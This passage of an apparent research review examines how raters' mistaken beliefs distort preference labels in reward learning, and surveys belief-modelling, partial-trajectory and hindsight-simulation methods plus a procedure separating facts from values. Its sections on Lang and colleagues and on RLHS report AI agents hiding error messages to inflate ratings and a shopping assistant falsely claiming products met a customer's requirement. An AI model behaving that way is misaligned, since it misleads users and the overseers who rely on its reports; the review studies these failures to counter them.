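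Newer studies have measured how often errors reach preference labels. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, and then inserted errors into one of them. Three people without special expertise compared each pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time and preferred the accurate answer in 77% of the remaining comparisons, so about 19% of all their labels favored the answer with the inserted errors.

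Mistakes at this rate do limited damage if they are random. The accurate answer still wins most comparisons, so a reward model still scores it higher, though by a smaller margin. Mistakes that all point the same way are more dangerous, because a language model can learn to produce whatever causes them. Confident wording may be one such cause. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied a task that people carried out jointly with an AI system. When hedges appeared on exactly the system's wrong contributions, people's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34% and their estimates of the system's correctness fell by 17 points, so the wording changed what people believed. When the system placed the hedges according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and acceptance did not change significantly. The study measured acceptance,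 not preference labels, but a rater who accepts a false claim will presumably label accordingly.

Citations may be another way false beliefs enter labels. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing AI systems that search the web. They added response features to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which went with higher scores. Citations that supported the attached claim had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273. The identification problem arises again here, because these correlations don't show whether users wrongly believed that the irrelevant citations supported the claims or simply liked having links to follow.

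Researchers judging answers to scientific questions respond differently to citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that supporting citations raised their preference for a response and irrelevant ones lowered it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, 31 PhD-level annotators penalized responses whose citations did not match the reference list. Expertise and access to the sources probably both make raters harder to impress with citations, though the studies do not separate the two effects.

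Better checking can keep some errors out of the labels. Findeis and colleagues gave AI annotators a tool that splits a response into separate claims and looks each one up on the web. On responses with planted errors, the tool raised GPT-4o's agreement with the truth from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with a more detailed one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise found that people who had an AI system's help in checking facts produced better labels than people who didn't, particularly on objective tasks.

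Hiring experts is only a partial remedy. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset with labels from both crowd workers and screened experts, and found that two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Expert and crowd labels still produced the same ranking of a set of AI models, because disagreements about single items average out over the whole ranking. But developers train reward models on the individual items, so they cannot treat one expert's label as the truth about a response.

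Checking also works only where someone can look up the answer. For other questions, three lines of research try to remove the effect of raters' beliefs by changing how developers interpret labels or what raters see before labeling.

### Modeling what the rater could not observe

Lang and colleagues, whose raters see only part of what an AI system did, also ask when a developer can work back from the labels to the rater's true values. The method needs the labels, a record of what the rater observed in each comparison, and a table of the rater's beliefs, B. Each row of B corresponds to something the rater might observe and lists the probabilities the rater then gives to every possible course of events. If G lists the rater's value for each course of events, then multiplying B by G gives the expected value of each observation, and

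P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′))))

where o and o′ are the two observations that the rater compares. With unlimited labels, the developer can learn BG up to an added constant. Getting from BG to G is then a matter of solving linear equations, which have a single solution only if the rater's beliefs provide enough different ones.

In the medical example, suppose the developer knows that a rater gives the drug an 80% chance of working but has not fixed the values of cure and harm in advance. The table of beliefs is

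| Observation | Cure | Harm | A week of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: the drug | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Response B: rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two equations cannot determine three unknown values. For example, raising the value of a cure by 1 and lowering the value of harm by 4 would leave every label unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Labels for another drug, which the rater thinks has a 50% chance of working, would rule this change out, because the change would lower that drug's expected value by 1.5. Comparisons of sure outcomes would also rule it out, because each row of B would then contain a single 1.

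The general result has the same form. Lang and colleagues assume that the value of a course of events is a sum of rewards, one for each situation along the way. They write Γ for the matrix that turns rewards into such sums. The labels determine G up to a constant if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of changes in value that leave every expected value the same. The image of Γ, im Γ, is the set of value functions that some choice of rewards can produce. The condition therefore means that no nonzero change in the rater's values can both fit the reward structure and leave the labels unchanged.

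The paper's examples involve an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages, so if a package is missing from the log, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will reward hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In another, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on a long, tedious report. A rater who is too suspicious will reward the tedious report, which they call overjustification. They prove that if ordinary training settles on behavior that is not the best, and the best behavior would have scored lower in training, the result must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

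Knowing the rater's beliefs completely solves only the second case, the tedious report, where the labels then determine the rater's values. In the hidden-errors case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the labels determine only an average of the two values. They are therefore compatible with an enormous reward for succeeding with the messages suppressed, and an agent trained on that reward would keep hiding errors. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never produced the best behavior, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs produced it three times. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels had left the values ambiguous.

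The method fails if the developer does not know B. Lang and colleagues prove that when the labels would otherwise determine G, a small enough error in B causes only a proportionately small error in G. For example, if the developer assumes that rater 1 gives the drug a 70% chance instead of 80%, the method will estimate that rater 1 values a week of illness at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The method uses the rater's beliefs to interpret the labels and cannot recover those beliefs from the labels. Beliefs also differ between raters, and nobody has probabilities for every possible course of events in a complicated task. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modeling what raters expect about the few features the raters care about, which is how Lang and Forré later represented the raters who watched the robot hand.

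### Learning goals from raters with mistaken forecasts

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, do without a table of beliefs. Their raters compare partial trajectories, which are short recordings of an AI system's actions and the situations they led to, cut off before the end. The model scores each recording by its bootstrapped return:

score = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T)

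Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action taken in it. The reward r expresses what the rater wants. The last term, V(s_T), is the rater's forecast of how much reward will follow after the recording stops. Developers put the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate r and V together, which requires only the recordings and the labels.

Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid, and each step carries a small penalty. One recording shows a short move to the left edge, and another shows a longer move with twice the total penalty. A rater may prefer the short move because they mistakenly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. Many reward-learning methods add up only the rewards within each recording, so they cannot account for this belief. A method proposed by Knox and colleagues scores each step by how far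 it falls short of the best available step, and assumes that the rater understands the grid. A developer using that method would conclude that something valuable is at the left edge. The bootstrapped return captures the mistake in the value term V, and the reward r still reflects the rater's desire for the treasure.

The labels make it possible to separate r from V because the rater's preference depends on r at every step but on V only at the end. If two recordings end in the same situation, V cancels, and the preference between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

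The main theorem relies on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the rater's preferences between complete, unending futures. The second is that the rater prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the complete futures they imagine following the first to those they imagine following the second. The imagined futures can be quite wrong, but the starting situation must not affect how often each situation comes up in the long run. Under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the rater's comparisons, and in every pair that does, r ranks complete futures as the rater does. False beliefs do not change this ranking because they affect only V and a constant that the representation subtracts from the reward at every step. Subtracting the same amount at every step does not change which future is better.

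Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid, but the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, which would put every corner close to the goal. Their labels differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the forecasts by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, because the forecasts then outweighed the rewards. Comparing only recordings that ended in the same place made learning faster.

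The method fails if the recordings do not show outcomes. Response A is a recording that stops before anything has happened to the patient, so everything the rater thinks about the drug is in V. For both rater 1 and rater 11, comparing it with response B reveals that one forecast is 0.3 higher than the other, but reveals nothing about r. The method becomes useful if the recordings continue until the drug has cured one patient and another has recovered after a week in bed. Both recordings then end with a healthy patient, so V cancels and the labels depend on 1 − v, as in a direct comparison of sure outcomes.

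Raters must also judge as the formula describes. Marklund and Van Roy show that if raters are wrong about the environment and score each step against the one they think would have been best, the bootstrapped return doesn't recover their goals either. This could easily happen with advice. A rater who reads that a patient took the drug and was cured might still mark the advice down because they think taking the drug was reckless.

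### Showing raters simulated consequences

Most responses to users do not come with a record of what happened afterwards, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating one. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI system answers a real or simulated user, who then decides what to do. A simulator generates the consequences, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing them. The rest of the training is the same as usual.

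Liang and colleagues define two values for the same conversation:

foresight value = the expected utility to the user, with the state of the world drawn from b_H(s | z_H)

hindsight value = the expected utility to the user, with the state of the world drawn from P_W(s | z_W)

In the foresight value, b_H is the rater's belief about the state s, and z_H is the rater's state of mind after the conversation. An AI system can raise this value by making the rater too optimistic. In the hindsight value, P_W is the simulator's belief, based on its own information z_W. The AI system can't influence this belief if developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. The response still affects what the user decides to do, as it should.

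A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value behind their label is within

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the difference they would perceive if they saw the whole future. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The theorem limits the error from stopping the simulation early. It doesn't limit the error from simulating the wrong thing.

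The main experiments simulated an online shop. The AI system could see each product's price and features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the simulator and the rater.

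| Feedback used to train Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction (from −1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback taught the AI system to please customers by misleading them. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The system trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

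The researchers then tested the finished systems on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the system trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. Ordinary labels from these people would have slightly favored the system that misled them. However, the feedback used to train both systems came from a language model, not from people.

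With hindsight, a rater compares a patient who took the drug and was cured, or harmed, with a patient who was ill for a week, rather than comparing a drug of uncertain benefit with a week of rest. The new options are close to sure outcomes, to which belief irrelevance applies. Raters 1 and 2, who agree about values but disagree about the drug, would then give the same labels. Similarly, if raters saw only what happened on each vacation, their opinions about an airline strike could no longer affect how a reward model ranks the two train journeys.

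A developer still has to combine the labels correctly. Suppose the simulator gives the drug a 60% chance of working, and raters see one simulated outcome at a time and label without noise. They prefer the drug to rest only when it cures the patient, which is in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the drug above rest. This would happen even if every rater were like rater 4, who values a week of illness at 0.7 and should therefore reject a drug worth 0.6. The drug would score higher whenever its simulated chance of working was above 50%, however mild or unpleasant the week of illness. This problem did not arise in the shop because each product either met the customer's requirement or did not. For the drug, a developer should first use comparisons of sure outcomes and gambles with stated odds to learn what a cure, harm and a week of illness are worth, and then weight those values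 by the chance that the drug works.

In hindsight simulation, that chance comes from the simulator. In the shop, the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement, which may be why even the small model did fairly well. For a disputed drug, it would need a success rate, so the developer would be choosing a shared belief, as in any ex post rule. Suppose the simulator shows the drug curing 80% of patients when it really cures only 20%. Raters who would have doubted the drug would see it succeed four times out of five and favor it in their labels. Raters' own mistakes may partly cancel when some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but a mistake in the simulator pushes every label in the same direction, so collecting more labels will not correct it.

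## When raters' facts and values can be told apart

Separating raters' beliefs from their values takes effort, so it matters how much of their disagreement is factual. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better for 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and listed ten causes.

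| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four separate causes) | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors, invented facts and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Only the last row is directly about facts. Errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset.

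These figures are only a rough guide to how often raters' beliefs differ, because Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements by what was visible in the responses. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. The researchers count this as a disagreement about refusals, but raters may also disagree about whether smacking a dog makes it fearful. The row for errors, by contrast, may include differences in values. The researchers point out that one rater may miss an error, which is a matter of belief, while another sees it and doesn't much mind. The figures also leave out false beliefs that every rater shares, since these cause no disagreement.

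Still, most disagreement about ordinary chat responses seems to concern style. Factual disagreement is probably more common in medical or legal advice, where a developer might hope to avoid it by hiring experts.

### Experts who disagree, and raters who disagree with themselves

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then separately scored 360 AI responses to invented prompts on eight factors, from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. It was 0.20 for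 correctness, which the rubric defined as conformity with clinical evidence. The psychiatrists agreed more about how well a response showed active listening than about its correctness.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a different clinical philosophy. The first began by asking whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores on average. The second looked for warmth and practical next steps. The third, who was the strictest, looked for attention to the user's cultural background. They differed most over how clearly a response should state the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where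 the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about norms, so further discussion would not resolve it. This is convincing for the limits of AI, where the two psychiatrists wanted different things, but less convincing for warmth. The second psychiatrist cared about warmth because a person who gets a cold reply "closes the chat and doesn't try again", a prediction that researchers could test by following users over time. A clinical philosophy combines values with forecasts, and a psychiatrist's score reflects both. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

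Each psychiatrist scored each response once, so the study could not check whether their scores were consistent. Other raters are often inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. In one, a person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were opinions that the rater seemed to have formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. But the cases show that some labels contain neither a belief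 nor a value that a developer could recover.

Discarding inconsistent raters to remove careless labels can also make the remaining group stricter. In a dataset of harm ratings called PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

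### What raters are for

How a developer should treat a disagreement depends on why they consulted raters. Coyne adds a third role to evidence and authority, called extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers were reluctant to hire people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a rater's only job is to judge as the designers would, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

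Raters who provide evidence need to know something that the designers don't. Coyne distinguishes evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, from evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. If the question is about a fact, a developer should look for expertise, and agreement between raters is a good sign. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, so voting makes things worse when most people have the facts wrong. If the question is about a community's opinion, the raters should be representative or be good judges of that opinion, and disagreement is part of the answer. If 30% of people find a word offensive, a developer who reports only the majority view loses the information they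 were looking for.

Raters with authority give developers a reason to act because of whom the raters represent, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and argues that they should be a random or representative sample of the public. Testing such raters against the designers' answers, or removing them for disagreeing with one another, makes no sense. Developers also need to justify how they weight the votes. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but it is easier to defend when those who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others.

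The choice between the drug and a week of rest raises questions for all of these roles:

| Role | Question | Suitable raters | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response fits the company's policy on medical advice? | People who judge as the designers do | Ask the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | How often does the drug work? | Pharmacologists | Check the trials |
| Evidence about a community | Would most patients find this response alarming? | A representative sample | Record the proportions |
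| Authority | How bad is a week of illness compared with a risk of harm? | A representative sample | Apply a fair rule |

A rater who labels overall preference answers all four questions at once. If the developer hires pharmacologists as raters, their dislike of being ill counts for more than other people's, but if it recruits a representative sample instead, the public's guesses about pharmacology determine the medical advice. Giving accurate raters more weight also gives their values more weight, unless the weighting applies only to their forecasts.

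Coyne recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and method of aggregation. This helps, but the usual dimensions don't separate facts from values. Even a question about dosage, which Coyne treats as purely factual, can involve both. A higher dose may cure more people but also cause nausea in more of them. Pharmacologists can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority on how much additional nausea is acceptable to cure more people.

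Published guidelines do not settle the matter either. OpenAI intended its first set of rules for model behavior, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), partly as guidance for the people who label its data, which puts them in the extension role. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and not steer them with an agenda. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists separate headings in that version for an objective point of view and for presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that the company did not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality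 at a very broad level".

These rules distinguish factual questions from contested values in what a model should say, but raters still have to know the facts to apply them. A rater can't tell whether a response about a drug is objective without some idea of how well the drug works. A company's reluctance to rule on moral questions doesn't justify deciding the drug's success rate by vote.

### Four conditions for separating beliefs from values

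A developer can collect raters' values separately from their beliefs if four conditions hold:

- Raters can understand each outcome without first settling the disputed fact.
- The value of an outcome does not depend on which state is the true one.
- Shared evidence narrows down the disputed probability enough to decide between the responses.
- Raters know what question they are answering.

The medical example meets the condition about describing outcomes, because someone who trusts the drug and someone who thinks it is useless can both imagine a cure, a week in bed or a bad reaction. They could not both value "getting effective treatment", because they disagree about which treatment is effective. A developer can often fix such a description by making it more concrete. For example, raters who disagree about whether smacking a dog is abuse can still say how bad it would be to have a dog that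 obeys but flinches when its owner raises a hand.

The condition about states is harder to meet than it looks, because regret can change how a rater values an outcome. A patient who rests for a week may feel worse about it after learning that the drug would have worked. Suppose a rater values the week of illness at 0.4 if the drug would have worked and 0.5 if it would have failed, and the drug has a 20% chance of working. Rest is then worth 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48, still far more than the drug's value of 0.2. Regret makes little difference here, and the developer can check for it by asking raters to value the week separately in each case. In other cases the state changes how much an outcome matters, as in Sprumont's argument that probabilities may express values, and the developer has to include the state in the description of each outcome.

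The amount of evidence needed depends on the choice. For a rater who values a week of illness at 0.5, the drug is better if it works more than half the time. If it worked for 20 of 100 patients in a trial, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 13% to 29%, and rest is better at every rate in that range. If the trial had only 10 patients and the drug worked for 4 of them, the interval would run from about 12% to 74%, and raters could reasonably still disagree. Evidence in mental health is often weaker still. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said that there is "no blood test for a good response", and another said that psychiatrists predict suicide risk correctly only 54% of the time.

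Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating the question may not reveal this, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

Even a question about a date can be ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Some people answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others answer 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A developer who treated these labels as conflicting evidence would wrongly assume that one group was mistaken. The solution is to ask a clearer question or accept both answers.

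Chua and colleagues tested how often several answers are acceptable by giving 20 Malaysian participants a total of 107 prompts with three responses each. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have given a figure of about 80%, so the result is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it may seem. But the study does show that a rater who has to choose one response may be rejecting another that they find acceptable.

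### Why "harmful" is difficult to divide

Suppose a user tells an AI system that they feel hopeless and have stopped seeing their friends, and the reply is warm but doesn't suggest professional help. If a developer asks raters whether the reply is harmful, the question fails most of the conditions. Judging whether the reply is harmful requires predicting its effect on the user, so raters can't answer without settling the disputed fact. There may be no good evidence about that effect. The question also doesn't specify whether "harmful" covers a small chance of serious harm, a missed opportunity to help, or only harm that the reply itself causes.

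Adding a second question may not be enough to separate raters' beliefs from their values. Jafari and colleagues asked the psychiatrists to rate the likelihood of harm and its severity separately, which is close to asking for a probability and a value. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk instead of judging the two separately. A developer who used the scores as a belief and a value would mostly be counting the same impression twice.

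Ratings from the public raise a similar problem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The ratings do not show whether men and women expected different effects on readers, cared differently about the same effects, or used the word "toxic" differently. If men underestimate how much distress a response causes, a developer should correct their ratings, but if they estimate the distress correctly and care less about it, the developer has to weigh their values against women's.

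Developers can still separate parts of the judgment by changing the question. They could ask raters how bad it would be for a person in distress to go without help for another year, and clinical researchers could estimate how often that happens after a reply that does not mention professional help. This would not work for insults, because the offense is itself the harm and there may be no later consequence to predict. For insults, developers need to know what the people concerned find offensive, which Coyne would count as evidence about a community.

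### A split procedure for the drug and the week of rest

For the medical example, a developer could divide the work into four steps:

1. Describe the outcomes in terms that don't assume the drug works or fails.
2. Ask a representative group of raters to value the outcomes.
3. Ask a separate group of reviewers to estimate the drug's success rate from trials.
4. Combine the values and the success rate with a rule announced in advance.

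To value a week of illness, the developer could ask each rater to choose between that week and a gamble with stated odds of a cure or harm, so that no rater has to judge whether the drug works. The developer changes the odds until the rater finds the two options equally good. Raters 1 and 2, who disagreed only about the drug, both find them equally good at a 50% chance of a cure. Rater 3, who can't afford to miss work, does so at 20%, and rater 4, who doesn't much mind being ill, at 70%. A week of illness is therefore worth 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 to the four raters, an average of 0.475.

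Suppose the reviewers report a success rate of 20%. The simplest rule, the ex post one, applies this shared probability to the raters' average values. Since every rater values a cure at 1 and harm at 0, the drug scores 0.2 and rest scores 0.475, so the rule recommends rest. Rater 1's belief that the drug works 80% of the time doesn't affect this result, but the value rater 1 puts on a week in bed counts as much as anyone else's. If a later trial finds a success rate of 60%, the developer can update the figure and recommend the drug without collecting new labels. Like other ex post rules with fixed weights on values, this one satisfies belief irrelevance.

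The developer has to announce the rule because the choice of rule can change the advice. At a success rate of 40%, rest still has the higher average expected utility, 0.475 to the drug's 0.4. But a developer wanting to protect the rater with the most to lose could score each response by its lowest expected utility for any rater. The drug would then win by 0.4 to 0.2, because rest is worth only 0.2 to rater 3. Unlike in relative maximin, every rater's expected utility here uses the same success rate, so the developer would be protecting a rater whose circumstances really are harder, not one who is merely pessimistic about the drug.

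A reward model can learn these scores directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a common alternative to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which developers train the model to predict raters' numerical scores by minimizing squared error. Developers could use the split scores as the target instead. Unlike a single label marking rest as better, this would preserve the size of the gap between two responses.

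The procedure does not cover length, clarity, tone and other things raters care about in a response. Raters would still need to compare these in the usual way, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give good writing relative to sound advice. Coyne accepts that separate dimensions leave this question open. But combining everything into a single label also gives each dimension a weight that no one chose.

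### Who decides what the evidence shows

The most obvious objection is that someone has to certify the success rate. An earlier proposal would have sent such questions to a "science court", where judges would hear arguments about disputed facts and leave the policy to others. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, uses a dispute over whether drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful to illustrate one difficulty. The judges would find it hard to settle the dispute because it is very hard to prove that something has no effect.

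Reviewers can avoid part of this difficulty by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. If a drug harms none of 300 patients in a trial, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%. The reviewers don't have to call the drug safe, because a developer can use 1% in the calculation as easily as zero. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar point in 1956. Richard Rudner had argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists need only state how probable the hypothesis is. Reviewers who do this still make value judgments when they decide which trials to trust and when to stop looking for more, but they don't decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable.

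A small group of reviewers may also miss things that raters know. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement is useful even on objective questions, and that majority voting can discard the opinions of the people who know most. They cite systems that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic. They suggest that people share their reasons as well as their judgments. A developer could therefore let raters send objections to the reviewers. If a nurse reports seeing a side effect that the trials did not record, the reviewers should investigate the report as evidence rather than count it as a vote, however many other raters have never heard of the side effect.

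Companies might choose reviewers who tell them what they want to hear. Coyne warns of a related problem, in which a company claims to rely on experts or the public but keeps control of the results, so that it appears less responsible for any harm. Publishing the reviewers' names, sources and estimates, and the rule for combining those estimates with raters' values, would make this easier to detect but would not prevent it.

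Another objection is that replacing people's beliefs with official figures is paternalistic. This would be a serious objection if the raters were choosing their own treatment, but they are helping to decide what an AI system tells other people. Correcting rater 1's 80% estimate doesn't stop rater 1 from taking the drug. Users' choices deserve more deference, and an AI system can respect them by saying that the drug works for about one patient in five and asking how hard it would be to take a week off. Raters' average values are most useful when the system has to make a recommendation without knowing what the user wants. The objection would be much stronger against a system that didn't mention the drug because most raters wouldn't take it.

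Sometimes the science is unsettled. If the reviewers can say only that the drug works between 30% and 60% of the time, its score lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a range that includes the 0.475 for rest. The evidence does not support the definite answer that choosing the midpoint would give. A developer should then prefer a third response, which explains that the studies disagree and describes what the patient would risk either way. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend treating strong disagreement between experts as a signal for more cautious behavior or human review. If the range were 10% to 40%, the average would still favor rest even if the reviewers disagreed about every trial.

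The procedure is also laborious. It takes reviewers' time, and questions about gambles are harder than choosing the better of two responses, so the answers may be noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues, who face the same objection to their consistency checks, suggest repeating only a small set of questions. The split procedure also saves some work, because different drugs can share outcomes. Comparing every pair among 50 drugs takes 1,225 comparisons per rater. If the drugs lead to the same six outcomes, and all raters agree on the best and the worst, each rater needs to value only the other four. The reviewers then estimate, once for all the raters, how likely each drug is to produce each outcome. For simpler requests, such as writing a limerick, an ordinary comparison is enough.
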